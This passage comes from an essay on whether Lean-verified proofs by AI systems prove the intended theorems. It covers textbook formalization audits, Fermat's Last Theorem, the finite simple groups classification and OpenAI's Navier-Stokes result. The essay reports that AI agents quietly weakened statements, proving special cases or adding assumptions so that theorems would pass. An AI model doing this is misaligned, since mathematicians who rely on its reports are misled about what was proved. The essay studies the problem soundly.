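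Human experts inspected one example book, and Rammal and colleagues report that the experts' conclusions agreed with the judges'. It is hard to know how far this agreement applies to the other 25 books, because they differ so much. The system formalized 98.9% of the real analysis statements, using 2,224 lines of Lean. For Lie groups, a topic in advanced algebra, it wrote 50,594 lines and formalized 40% of the statements. Books that require more new material give the system more definitions to get wrong.

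The total of 2,855 is also lenient, because a statement counts as a success even if its proof uses another statement from the book whose own proof is unfinished. In slides from June 2026, Meta (2026) listed work with Lean experts on faithfulness checking and "anti-cheating" among the project's next steps.

### An outside audit of three projects

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib barely covers. The agent fully formalized 84 of the book's 175 statements and stated another 12 without finishing the proofs. An AI judge then audited the results by checking whether each Lean statement implied the textbook version and whether the textbook version implied the Lean one. If both implications hold, the statement counts as faithful. If only the first holds,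 the Lean version is stronger than the book's, which the audit accepts. If the first fails, the statement counts as divergent, because the textbook's claim does not follow from what Lean checked. The judge also had to consider whether the two versions were similar in meaning, since any two provable statements imply each other.

The judge marked 42% of the statements in the team's own project as divergent. Meek and colleagues also audited two projects by others, and the judge marked 25% of the statements as divergent for *M2F* and 18% for RepoProver, an earlier Meta system. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes using RepoProver to formalize a 500-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics.

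Two of the researchers, both with Lean expertise, regraded 20 of the verdicts on their own project. They agreed with all 10 acceptances and 8 of the 10 rejections. The judge made the same kind of mistake in the other two rejections. For example, the book calls a matrix stable if some constant C bounds the size of all its powers. The Lean definition takes the bound as an input, which is common practice in Mathlib, but the judge treated the input as an extra assumption. If one rejection in five is a false alarm, the 42% falls to about 34%, though ten rejections are too few for a reliable correction.

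In several of the real errors, the agent had done only part of the work. One textbook theorem covers matrices of every size n × n, but the agent had proved seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to 7. One definition introduces three related quantities, but the Lean version defined only one. The agent had also made other theorems easier to prove by adding assumptions.

The direction of an implication is easy to get wrong, even for specialists. In one case, the Lean version of an identity dropped assumptions that the identity never needed. This made the Lean version stronger than the textbook version, so the judge should have accepted it under the audit's own rule. The judge marked it as divergent instead, and Meek and colleagues call that verdict correct.

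The two audits of *M2F* compared different things, so the 25% figure does not necessarily contradict the experts' 3%. *M2F*'s experts read the source passages. For 1,834 of 1,864 statements, Meek and colleagues had only the short English descriptions that *M2F* had written next to the Lean code. A mismatch could mean that the description is wrong and the Lean is right, and a match would be weak evidence that the Lean is right, because the same system wrote both.

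Meek and colleagues suggest that their project did worst of the three because Mathlib has so little numerical analysis for an agent to build on. That is plausible, but the projects also used different systems, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the subject.

### A short statement and 62 definitions

A person can avoid many of these problems by writing the statement. Ilin and Nugent (2026) did this in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* for Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry. (A "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.) Their statement takes five lines and uses only definitions from Mathlib, so the AI agent could not make the theorem trivial by defining something badly. The agent followed a textbook proof and finished in nine working days. Anyone who trusts Mathlib and reads those five lines knows what Lean has checked.

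Nugent and Ilin also wanted to know whether other people could build on the roughly 5,000 lines behind the theorem, so one of them, a Lean expert, spent a week reviewing the code. The agent had written 62 definitions, and the reviewer considered only one well made. The other 61 were not necessarily false, but some duplicated Mathlib definitions under misleading names, and others were so narrow that they served a single step of the proof. Two AI agents then spent about two weeks working through the reviewer's comments. They handled specific requests well, such as removing an unnecessary assumption from a theorem, but their definitions did not improve.

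This hardly matters for a single theorem, because the reader never needs those 62 definitions, but it matters a great deal for a textbook, whose definitions are meant for others to use. Ilin and Nugent advise experts to concentrate on definitions, theorem statements and overall organization, and to leave repairs with a clear end point to AI agents.

### How long the reading takes

These projects publish far more about the machines' work than about the time people spent reading.

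| Project | What people read | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| *M2F* | Every theorem and lemma awaiting proof | 875 statements; later 2,089, with two experts |
| Lee and colleagues | Every exercise, with two mathematicians on each | 430 exercises, in batches of at most ten |
| *Beyond LLM Judge* | Cases that the checks and AI auditors left open | About 1,000 entries in two person-months |
| Ilin and Nugent | All of the code behind one theorem | About 5,000 lines in one week, with one expert |
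| Meek and colleagues | A sample of an AI judge's verdicts | 20 statements, with two experts |
| Rammal and colleagues | One example book | 1 book of 26 |

If a person-month is 160 hours, the rate in *Beyond LLM Judge* is about 19 minutes per entry. That time covers all the human work on the project, not just reading, and many of the entries do not yet have the "verified" tag. At Ilin and Nugent's pace, one expert would need about 100 weeks to read the 500,000 lines of ATLAS. But their reviewer was judging the quality of the code, including proofs, so checking only the statements would be faster.

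The automated work is much cheaper. The main checks in *Beyond LLM Judge* cost about 30 cents per statement and take two minutes. Ilin and Nugent's project used AI services worth about $13,000 at list prices, but they paid for a $200 subscription instead. Gloeckle and colleagues formalized their textbook in a week with 30,000 AI agents, and estimate that this cost no more than the salaries of a team of human experts. ATLAS took about a week per book and used 183 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in total, or about 64 million for each statement it counted as a success.

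### Why textbooks are a favorable case

Textbook authors write for readers new to the subject, so they usually define terms before using them and state their assumptions. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), which formalizes a course on probability, describes Terence Tao's *Analysis I* as a natural blueprint for formal work because of its careful exposition. Many people can also review a formalized textbook, since anyone who has taught a course on the material knows what the theorems should state.

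It also helps that the results are already known. When Aristotle found its counterexample to the exercise about powers of 1 + p, the statement had to be missing a condition, because the result is standard for n ≥ 2. With a new theorem, a counterexample might mean that the translation is faulty or that the theorem is false, and someone would have to find out which.

Textbook statements contain more mistakes than one might expect. *Beyond LLM Judge* ran its checks on 245 textbook statements from *Beyond Compilation* that an AI judge had passed as faithful. Experts reviewed the flagged statements and found defects in the source text of 43. Some of these defects may arise because a statement taken out of its book can lose an assumption made earlier in the text.

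One of the 43 concerns a complex function f that is differentiable on and around the unit disk, with f(0) ≠ 0. The text says that a single constant C satisfies

|1 − (the first m + 1 terms of the Taylor series of f, divided by f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every m and every z in the disk. The Lean version says the same thing, and the AI judges accepted it. But the claim is false. If f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, it becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails when z is close to 0. The numerical check found this counterexample, but a counterexample does not show what the author meant to write. In the exercise about powers of 1 + p the repair was obvious, whereas here someone has to go back to the book and work out which inequality the argument needs.

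## Three theorems whose statements differ greatly in length

A textbook has hundreds of statements to review, while a famous theorem has only one. How much work that one statement takes depends on its definitions, and the length of the proof is a poor guide. Three Lean projects from 2026 illustrate the range:

| | Lean proof | Definitions to be read outside Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | None |
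| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | None, only a statement | Over 10,000 lines |

### Fermat in one line

In August 2026 a team at Anthropic set its AI model Claude to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other Lean. Over 11 days, a group of Claude agents wrote and proved the 29,511 theorems that lead to it, along with about 533,000 smaller lemmas. They built on Mathlib and on two earlier projects led by people.

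One correct way to write the theorem is:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This is Buzzard's false version with the zeros excluded. The reader has to check the exponent, the three conditions and the kind of number, and everything else comes from Mathlib. The kind of number matters because the same formula is false for real numbers, where 1³ + 1³ equals the cube of ∛2.

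Anthropic ran Comparator, the tool that compares a proved statement with one in a separate file. It confirmed that the two matched and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms. The team also derived Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from theirs. Rerunning the proof is much harder than reading the statement. Buzzard writes on Xena that his machine ran out of memory and that Anthropic gave him temporary access to one with 96 cores.

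The 13 million lines include new definitions of some difficult objects, such as modular curves, but nobody has to read them to trust the final theorem. If an intermediate theorem is false, Lean won't accept a proof of it. If it is true but too weak, the next step that relies on it will fail. One late lemma was false because it cancelled a multiplication by r from both sides of an equation between two maps without requiring the maps to respect addition, which would have made the step valid. Shifting one map by a point that becomes zero when multiplied by r gives a counterexample. An agent reviewing the lemma had accepted it, but another agent objected about an hour and a half before the whole proof was finished. If nobody had objected, the agents would have wasted time on a lemma with no proof, but the final theorem could still have been trusted.

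The protection covers only the final theorem. The project includes several famous results, among them Ribet's theorem and Mazur's theorem, but only in the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. Its documentation warns against citing any of them as a formalization of the general theorem. Anyone who wanted to use "Ribet's theorem" from these files would have to read its statement and definitions carefully.

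### What a reader has to read

Almost thirty years earlier, Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, had imagined receiving a machine-checked proof of this theorem. Pollack separates the question of whether the file contains a valid proof, which a machine can answer, from the question of which theorem it proves. To answer the second question, a reader needs the assumptions, the formal statement, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly, but can skip everything else, however long it is. A program can pick out the parts to read, though the reader then has to trust it to leave nothing out.

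In *Asking the Right Question*, a short essay from Stanford, Miranda (2026) uses the same observation to argue for optimism about supervising AI. Language models write faster than anyone can read, so a person who tries to check all of their reasoning will fall behind. If the model writes its argument in Lean, the kernel can check the proof and the person only has to check the claim. Miranda's example is again Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof that is beyond most people. Miranda concedes that checking a translation is not trivial, and that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. Miranda also grants that the reader must understand the definitions and assumptions, but calls these "a much smaller object" than the proof.

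Miranda's argument holds for Fermat's Last Theorem and for any other theorem whose definitions a reader already trusts. Otherwise, even if the definitions are much shorter than the proof, perhaps no one has read all of them.

Pollack's claim that the meaning of a formal theorem is no harder to determine than that of a theorem in a journal is true of Fermat's Last Theorem but not of every theorem. When a journal article mentions a well-known object, readers know it by name and can look it up. If no trusted Lean library defines the object, the formal statement has to include a definition built from simpler parts, and the reader has to recognize the object from that definition.

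Those parts can take far more work than a reader of the text would expect. Buzzard gave an example on Lean Zulip (2025), the Lean community's chat forum. The mathematician Peter Scholze had challenged Lean users to formalize a technical theorem. The written proof reduced the theorem to a concrete claim about undergraduate-level objects in fewer than ten lines, then proved that claim in about eight pages. The community formalized the eight pages in six months. The reduction took over a year, because it involved Ext groups, which Lean's library did not yet have.

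### A five-line theorem and 5,600 lines of definitions

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) lists them as the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Scientific American called the theorem itself "quite simple" in 2015, but the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

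In October 2026, the AI company Axiom announced a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the proof contains 2.05 million declarations and draws on 715 papers and books. The project found 34 notable problems in the published arguments, but none changed the list of groups.

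The Lean statement is in Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. It takes five lines, but its file imports over 250,000 lines from the library. Buzzard estimates on Xena that about 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions a reader needs, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. That is less than one line for every 7,000 in the proof, so Miranda's comparison of sizes still holds. At the pace of Ilin and Nugent's reviewer, one expert could review the 5,600 lines in little more than a week. But Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups.

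Reading may also be a poor way to check such definitions. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented a Lean statement of the classification well before any Lean proof existed. It defined most of the six sporadic groups known as the pariahs by presentations. A presentation determines a group by naming a few elements and listing equations that they satisfy, such as a² = 1. A single wrong exponent can produce a different group, or one with a single element, and the equations will look just as plausible. A participant in a Lean Zulip discussion (2024) expected the sporadic groups to be easy to define in Lean, but thought that proving anything about the definitions would be much harder.

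### When a proof is evidence for its statement

In his post, Buzzard calls Axiom's proof "by far the strongest evidence" that the classification statement is correct. The proof does rule out many mistakes in the statement, although using it as evidence may sound circular, since we review a statement to find out what its proof is worth.

Suppose the person or AI system writing the list leaves out a group. The Tits group, which has 17,971,200 elements, is easy to miss. The first group in ²F₄, one of the Lie-type families, is not simple, but half of its elements form the Tits group, which is. Someone who includes only the simple members of the family will therefore omit it. The Lean statement that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and because a false statement has no valid proof, Axiom's agents could never have finished.

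A wrong exponent in the definition of a sporadic group has the same effect. The entry then defines a different group, so the intended group is missing from the list and the statement is false. If the theorem is true, each sporadic entry defines one specific group, and the infinite families are correct, then all 26 sporadic entries must define real sporadic groups, though two entries could still have each other's names. This follows because the 26 real sporadic groups are all different and none belongs to a family, so each must match a separate entry.

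The second condition matters because the proof still works if a definition admits too many groups. Many groups of Lie type are groups of matrices over a finite field (a finite number system with division). Suppose someone defined "of Lie type" to mean any group of such matrices. The definition sounds reasonable, but *every* finite group can be written this way, by representing each element as a matrix that shuffles coordinates. The classification would then have a proof of about a page, but it would no longer rule out any finite simple group.

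A mistake that crude is very unlikely, because the proof has 43.1 million lines and follows the published argument. AI agents often take shortcuts, as they did in Meta's textbook project, so some agent would probably have noticed this one. But a smaller mistake would not shorten the proof much. For example, the sporadic group J₁ consists of 7 × 7 matrices over the field with 11 elements. If one family's definition accidentally admitted all simple groups of 7 × 7 matrices, J₁ would belong to that family, and the theorem would be true even if the entry for J₁ were wrong. Most of the 15,000-page argument would still be necessary, so reviewers could not detect the mistake from the length of the Lean proof.

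In general, a successful proof rules out errors that make the statement false, but not errors that leave it true. Suppose a theorem has the form "every A is a B". If the definition of B is too narrow, the theorem is too strong and can't be proved unless the stronger claim also happens to be true. If the definition of B is too broad, the theorem is too weak but can still be proved. Errors in the definition of A have the opposite effects. If "simple group" included groups that are not simple, the classification would be false. If it included only groups with fewer than 100 elements, the theorem would be true but almost worthless, and if it included no groups at all, the theorem would be vacuous.

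This suggests a way to catch definitions that are too broad, which is to prove a second theorem that uses the same definition as an assumption. If the Lean definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, also admitted some smaller group, no one could prove that every group satisfying the definition has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) proves theorems of this kind. It constructs groups from codes, lattices and other concrete objects, and proves how many elements they have and that they are simple. It covers fifteen of the sporadic groups, not yet including the Monster, and eight infinite families, six of them of Lie type.

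These theorems identify a group almost completely. Two finite simple groups with the same number of elements are the same group, except for one pair with 20,160 elements and certain members of two infinite families, the orthogonal and symplectic groups. (Höhn separates those by counting elements of order two.) For a sporadic group, a reader could therefore skip the definition and compare one number with a published table. To test Axiom's theorem this way, someone has to prove the same facts about the definitions in Tau Ceti, or prove that those definitions give the same groups as Höhn's. An AI system can write those proofs and Lean can check them.

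### A statement without a proof

None of this evidence is available for the Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, which a contributor had submitted to a Google DeepMind collection of formal conjectures by the time of Buzzard's post in November 2026. The submission contained a statement and no proof. It needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, so a reader would have about twice as much to check as for the classification.

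The Hodge conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations over the complex numbers. Mathematicians assign each shape a collection of "classes" that record its holes. Some of these classes come from smaller polynomial shapes inside the larger one, through a rule called the cycle class map. Classes that pass a certain test are called Hodge classes, and the conjecture says that every Hodge class is a combination, with rational coefficients, of classes that come from smaller shapes. Mathlib does not have the cycle class map, which is one reason the formal statement is so long.

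A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture can contain the same kinds of error. If its definition of a Hodge class is so strict that only zero qualifies, the conjecture becomes trivially true. If it uses integer coefficients instead of rational ones, the conjecture becomes false, as mathematicians have known since the 1960s. Refuting that version would be as misleading as refuting Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

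For a conjecture, reviewers can still use known special cases as tests. Solomon Lefschetz proved the simplest important case in the 1920s. A Lean proof of that case using the new definitions would be good evidence that they fit together correctly. But it would not catch the error about coefficients, because Lefschetz's result also holds with whole-number coefficients. Reviewers would need a different test, such as trying to formalize a known counterexample to the whole-number version. They can choose such a test only if they have already thought of the mistake it is meant to catch.

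So Miranda's argument helps least here, where there is no proof for the kernel to check and all of the work is in the statement. The designers of Lean's AI formalization leaderboard avoid the problem by preferring tasks that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's definitions and "perhaps with a page or so" of additions. This is sensible for a benchmark, but good scores are weak evidence that AI systems can handle mathematics that needs thousands of lines of new definitions.

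### Reviewing a definition once

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to review because Mathlib's contributors had already defined the natural numbers and their powers, and thousands of theorems use those definitions. Pollack expected formal mathematics to work this way. A community would build shared libraries, check them independently and use them widely, so readers could trust that the definitions mean what they should. If reviewers accepted definitions of the sporadic groups and the Lie-type families into Mathlib, the classification could be stated in a few lines, and readers would have nothing else to review.

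Wide use makes a definition safer because more people look at it and because each new theorem is another chance to expose a mistake. A definition that is too broad can go unnoticed in the conclusion of one theorem but cause trouble as an assumption in another. The definitions in Anthropic's Fermat proof have had much less of this testing because most of them serve a single purpose. According to Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published with the proof, about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. When every file restates what it needs, other people have no shared version to test.

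The burden on each reader should therefore fall as libraries grow, at least for established mathematics. But somebody has to review each definition first, and the delay is now in that review. Mathlib had over 2,600 contributions awaiting a decision in mid-2026, and its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI wrote for them. AI-written definitions may also need closer attention than human ones. In the lecture slides *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, Testa (2026) says they are more likely to misstate what they are meant to describe, because AI agents are less aware of context. Testa gives no figures, but Ilin and Nugent's reviewer also found AI-written definitions poor.

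AI systems are already building libraries much faster than Mathlib can absorb them. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a 16-million-line version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, released in November 2026. Other projects can import its definitions, and each Lean declaration has a tag that leads to the matching passage in the original. A reviewer doesn't have to search for the passage, but still has to compare it with the declaration. If other projects import the definitions before anyone has made that comparison, they will be reusing unreviewed work. Heavy use would expose some of the errors but spread the rest to other projects.

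Pollack suggests that in a distant future, mathematicians will state new conjectures directly in terms of accepted formal definitions, and nobody will have to ask whether a formal statement really expresses the intended theorem. That would remove the risk of a bad translation, but new research will keep adding definitions, and a new definition might still fail to capture the idea its author had in mind. This was the difficulty with Euler's polyhedra long before anyone wrote mathematics for a computer.

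## The Navier-Stokes result: the official problem solved, another question intended

Stating the Navier-Stokes problem takes little more than calculus, and its official wording has been public since 2000. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem and that Lean had checked the result. Within two weeks, specialists said the company had met the official terms without answering the question most of them cared about.

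### Four official statements

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and div u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point and moment and p is the pressure. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up friction (ν is the viscosity), the push from high pressure toward low, and an external force f, such as gravity. The second equation says that the fluid never piles up or thins out.

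A solution blows up if it starts smooth and the fluid's speed then grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blow-up would mark a point where the equations stop describing fluids correctly.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who settled whether solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official problem. The current copy, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

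| | The fluid fills all of space | The flow repeats in every unit cube |
|---|---|---|
| Without a force, a smooth solution always exists | A | B |
| With some smooth force, no smooth solution exists | C | D |

Fefferman explains that the choice gives solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping "the heart of the problem".

If statement A is false, then statement C is true, because the force in C is allowed to be zero. But A and C could both be true, in which case fluids would blow up only when something pushed them in a particular way. Someone can therefore win the prize by proving C, without finding out what a fluid does when left alone.

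### Working backward from the flow to the force

OpenAI proved C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The successful group, about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model, reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

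OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a fluid that starts at rest in a bounded region. A smooth force sets it moving, and its speed becomes unbounded at time 1 although its energy stays bounded. The proof works backward from the flow to the force, since substituting any flow's velocity and pressure into the equation gives the force that would produce it.

Blow-up is easy to arrange this way if the force can blow up too. Let φ be any nonzero smooth vector field that satisfies div φ = 0 and vanishes outside a ball, and let u(x, t) = φ(x/(1 − t))/(1 − t). As t approaches 1, this flow shrinks to a point and its energy falls to zero, while its speed and the force it needs go to infinity. If a Lean statement required the force to be smooth only before time 1, this example would prove it. Fefferman's text requires the force to be smooth at all times, so a reviewer who compared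 the two would catch the omission.

The hard part was keeping the force smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that gets thinner and faster. At time τ before the blowup, its radius is proportional to τ^(1/2), its length to τ^(1/2 − h) and its top speed to τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. Its energy, proportional to volume times speed squared, therefore scales as τ^(1/2 − 3h), which tends to zero. But the flow would need an infinite force where the vortex meets the calmer fluid outside. The agents added ripples there that carry momentum and cancel the infinite part of the force. A tiny external force starts each ripple, and the vortex's motion makes it grow.

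Statement C says that *no* smooth solution exists for this force, so the proof must also rule out a second solution that starts the same way and never blows up.

### What the specialists objected to

Howlett's Scientific American article *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who considers the Clay problem settled but adds that "the most important problem is unsolved". Most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own internal forces, without the external force f. Some regard option C, which allows that force, as a loophole.

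Diego Córdoba disagrees. He told Howlett that including a force "makes complete sense", because every known fluid is subject to one. Córdoba has a stake in this because he and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach that uses forces. But Martínez-Zoroa acknowledged that most other groups had been studying fluids without a force.

Fefferman said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Since he wrote the official text, this is good evidence that C was meant as a real option. He also explains there why the official problem has no walls around the fluid. A blow-up near a wall might come from the fluid's contact with the wall, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". The specialists who object to the force make much the same argument.

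Ten days after the announcement, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) showed in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that OpenAI's method depends heavily on the force. They proved that a flow cannot blow up under an analytic force if its average around the axis grows at certain rates and its core is perfectly symmetric about the axis, both of which are true of OpenAI's vortex. A force is analytic if its values in any small region determine it everywhere nearby. A force of zero is analytic, so the theorem also covers a fluid with no force.

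The proof uses the symmetric core. If the force is analytic, then so is the velocity at each moment before the blow-up, and the core's symmetry must extend to the whole flow. This rules out OpenAI's ripples, which vary around the axis. Constantin and colleagues prove that a fully symmetric flow with these growth rates stays smooth. The theorem does not cover OpenAI's force, which is smooth but not analytic.

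Howlett reports this as proof that OpenAI's method "can never work" without a contrived force. That is fair for this vortex and its close relatives, but the theorem doesn't rule out an unforced blow-up of a different shape, so it leaves A and B open.

It's also unclear how unusual the force has to be. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) builds on OpenAI's theorem to show that, by some measures of distance, every smooth force is arbitrarily close to one that makes the solution break down. This fails for stricter measures, which give more weight to fine detail. A force that causes breakdown can therefore be very small by a coarse measure and still have elaborate structure at small scales.

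### What a comparison with the official text can find

OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository of Lean files, describes its main results in nearly the same words as C and D and includes instructions for running Comparator. A reviewer would check that the Lean version has the right conditions on the force, the starting velocity and the energy, and would be right to pass it if everything matched. The objection about the force would not come up, because both texts include the force.

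For statement D, even this comparison is harder than it sounds. In *Localisation and Compactness Properties of the Navier–Stokes Global Regularity Problem*, Tao (2013) found what he called a "technical loophole" in the official wording, which required the velocity to repeat from one cube to the next but not the pressure. A pressure that keeps falling in one direction pushes the whole fluid that way, which is equivalent to watching the fluid from an accelerating vehicle. Tao proved that, because of this extra freedom, the forced periodic problem, read literally, was equivalent to the unforced one.

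A proof of D as originally worded would therefore also have disproved B and answered the specialists' question for repeating flows. An erratum to the official text now requires the pressure to repeat too. A word-for-word Lean translation of the original text would have stated a much harder problem than Fefferman intended. Reviewers of OpenAI's version of D should check that it includes the pressure condition, because without it the Lean proof would also have disproved B, which OpenAI does not claim to have done.

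A formal statement is easier to trust if someone wrote it before there was a proof, since nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. Lean versions of the Millennium problems existed by December 2025. That month, people on Lean Zulip discussed turning open problems into challenge files, which are short Lean files that contain only the claimed statement. One participant warned that these statements could be wrong.

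Most readers did not check the statement. In the comments on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on a computational complexity blog, someone asked how much confidence the Lean proof deserved. Another commenter answered that a mistake in the formal statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, and that "presumably" somebody had checked the statement carefully by then. The commenter was guessing, which was reasonable for such a famous problem.

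### Raising the objection and deciding it

An AI system that knew the literature could probably have raised the objection about the force. Tao had listed the forced and unforced versions as separate conjectures and mapped which ones imply which. OpenAI's staff also knew the difference, since they gave the versions to different agents. A system asked what a specialist would want to know about the result could have replied that it proves C, that A and B are still open, and that most researchers have worked on the unforced problem. All of that was public, so the objection required no new idea, though nobody tested whether a system would raise it.

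A program could also have noticed how OpenAI presented the result. The abstract of its paper describes a fluid that "starts from rest" and develops unbounded velocity, but does not mention a force. A specialist can infer one, because a fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it. Other readers of the paper learn of the force only from the introduction, although the company's announcement mentions it.

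Deciding whether the objection counts against the result is a different kind of task, because the answer depends on the purpose. The prize is judged by the official text. For understanding fluids, what matters is whether a blow-up caused by a carefully chosen force is interesting, and Córdoba and Silvestre disagree about that while agreeing on every mathematical fact. Mathematics can still change people's minds about it. Howlett quotes Silvestre as saying that the theorem of Constantin and colleagues essentially proves that the forced problem was different from "the problem we really wanted to solve". An AI system could prove theorems like that one and give an opinion about which problem matters more, but mathematicians would have no particular reason to defer to it on what they want to know.

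The Erdős problem that misled an AI agent at Google DeepMind had flawed wording that failed to express what its author meant. The Navier-Stokes problem was worded as its author intended, but other people wanted something else. A reviewer who asks about a problem's intent may therefore also have to ask whose intent. Dozens of specialists were ready to ask that about the Navier-Stokes problem, but few of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October are likely to get that attention.

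### Whether the Lean proof supports the written one

OpenAI published a paper of more than 160 pages along with the Lean files. In October 2026 Bastounis and colleagues raised the separate question of whether the Lean proof gives any assurance that the paper's argument is correct.

They distinguish two tasks called autoformalization. In the easier one, the AI starts with a correct formal statement and a written proof, and uses the written proof as a guide until Lean accepts *some* proof of the statement. This does not show that the written proof is right. In the harder one, the AI has to translate the whole text, so that every definition, lemma and step in Lean has the same content as the original.

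They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of it, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas the polynomial is 1. The model was supposed to write that argument in Lean, but it instead produced a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean therefore verified the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

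Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's paper and its Lean files differ. One is a lemma about solving an equation for functions on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using derivatives of the given function F. The bound uses m + 4 of them in the paper and m + 5 in Lean, so the Lean lemma is weaker.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both break F into waves, each labeled by a pair k of whole numbers. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by a further |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. The resulting terms shrink at least as fast as about 1/|k|³, and in two dimensions their sum is finite. The Lean proof uses a sum of terms like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative.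 The paper's stronger bound therefore looks correct, even though the Lean lemma does not establish it. The gap is unlikely to matter for the theorem, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order.

The other difference is in the step meant to rule out a second solution. The paper and the Lean files both bound the effect of pressure on the difference between two solutions, but the bounds and the arguments differ. The paper cites a known theorem about certain integral operators. The Lean proof avoids that theorem by using a more elementary bound, which has an extra term involving how fast the velocity changes in space.

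Neither difference casts doubt on the formal theorem. The kernel checked the whole Lean proof, which does not use the paper's version of either lemma. Even if the paper's argument were wrong at both points, C and D would still be true, provided that the formal statements are faithful. Bastounis and colleagues accept this and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that people should still check the paper, because the proof Lean accepted is a different one.

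That advice is sound, but they overstate it when they write that a correct formal proof gives no information about the written one. A Lean proof shows at least that the conclusion is true, and arguments for true conclusions are more often right than arguments for false ones. OpenAI also describes the files in the repository as formalizations of the "results" in its papers, which is a weaker claim than calling them translations of the proofs. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism.

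Some later work depends on the paper, not just the formal theorem. Constantin and colleagues took the two features of the vortex from statements in OpenAI's paper, and note that they did not verify its construction. According to OpenAI, the Lean results establish that for some force no smooth solution exists, but they don't describe the vortex. If the paper were wrong about the symmetric core, the theorem of Constantin and colleagues would still be true, but it might not apply to OpenAI's flow.

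The best support for the written argument comes from people who have worked through it. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) rebuilds the vortex with a new, simpler model of its core. Lei and Ren completed the account in November with *Part II*, which covers the ripples and obtains a smooth force and an unbounded velocity. They claim no original mathematics and wrote the papers to make the proof readable. This took about two months, after AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours and formalized it in 17.

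AI can help with this comparison too. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in each of the two passages, and it described them in a little over three minutes each time. They called checking its answers by hand "delicate and highly time consuming". Their prompts were leading, since they told the model they suspected a mistranslation, and two successes aren't evidence of how often it would raise a false alarm.

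### What the theorem about ambiguity rules out

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can do the harder task in every case, because no program can always tell whether a phrase such as "the least n for which this equation has no solution" refers to anything.

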